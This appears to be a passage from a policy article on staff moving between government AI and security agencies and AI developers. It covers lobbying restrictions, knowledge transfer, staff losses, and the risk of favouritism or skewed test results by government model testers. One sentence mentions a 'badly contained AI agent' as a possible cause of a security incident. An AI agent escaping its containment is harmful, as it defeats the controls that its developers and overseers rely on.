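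In one of its last cases, the old committee reviewed the appointment of Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister, as an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025. It saw a risk that people would think he offered unfair access to government, and told him not to lobby the government for the companies until two years after he had left office. Most sanctions for breaking the rules are weak, though ministers who commit serious breaches can now lose their severance pay. An AI developer that ignored the conditions could still do itself lasting harm, because it needs government officials to trust it.

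AISI's testers could often join a company whose models they test. A sensible manager would therefore move a tester of any grade off a company's models as soon as the tester and the company start discussing a job.

### Shared knowledge and lost staff

People who have worked in both government and AI companies know what information is useful to each. Someone who has written intelligence warnings can tell a developer which logs an investigator will ask for, and an agency can learn from someone who has trained frontier models when a threatening-looking file is routine. Transformer reports that many people think CAISI has some of the best technical staff in Washington, and gives Christiano as its main example. But the Mythos decision showed that hiring experts from developers doesn't by itself give an agency influence.

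Trust is harder to judge, because former officials who join a company may not be open with the government. Joe Sullivan prosecuted computer crime before he became Uber's security chief. In 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a felony, because he had hidden a theft of user data while regulators were investigating the company's security.

In AI, some of the biggest threatened losses of government staff came from the government itself. The White House had hired 250 AI specialists by October 2024, but in February 2025 the administration planned to dismiss 497 probationary employees at NIST, according to Lawfare. AI developers didn't cause that plan, though they could have hired some of those people. Evidence for the usual complaint, that companies drain the government of talent, includes older figures on cyber staff. The Washington Post reported in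 2018 that 8 or 9 per cent of the NSA's hackers and watch-centre staff left each year, compared with about 6 per cent of its scientific and technical staff overall.

Departures to AI companies do less damage to government agencies if people come back. Infobae reported that General Rudd told senior NSA staff he might choose the heads of his new mission centres from outside the agency, which worried people connected with the NSA. A former NSA manager who had spent two years at an AI developer might be a good choice to head the AI centre, though she would have to stay out of some decisions about that developer at first.

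### Favouritism and a narrower view of the threat

There is no good study of favouritism towards AI developers, so the best evidence comes from elsewhere. In defence, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in 2008 that 52 contractors employed 2,435 former senior and procurement officials. At least 422 could have worked on contracts related to their old agencies, and at least nine could have worked on the same contracts they had once overseen. GAO did not show that any of them had favoured a company.

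Research in other fields shows that favouritism can start before anyone changes jobs. Economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But in financial regulation, Ed deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers at the US markets regulator who later joined firms that defend clients in enforcement cases had, on average, been tougher enforcers, perhaps to demonstrate their skill.

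A government tester who wants a job at an AI developer might hope to impress it by finding a serious flaw, but might also hesitate to publish the flaw for fear of annoying it. Agencies can reduce the temptation to skew results by having two people sign off on each result and recording who changes it. A ban on hiring from developers would be worse, because it would exclude many of the people who best understand the models.

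People who switch sides may also bring their old employer's blind spots. Former intelligence officers have spent their careers focused on foreign states, and may suspect a spy when the cause is a colleague stealing for money or a badly contained AI agent. Engineers from an AI company may trust its controls because they built them. Nobody seems to have measured either effect in AI.

An AI developer that hires a security chief from the NSA or GCHQ should apply the same limits on copying model weights to that person as to everyone else, because people with intelligence backgrounds can still be disloyal. Peter Williams worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency before he ran Trenchant, a company that makes hacking tools for the US government and its allies. In October 2025 he pleaded guilty to stealing at least eight of Trenchant's secret tools and selling them to a Russian broker.
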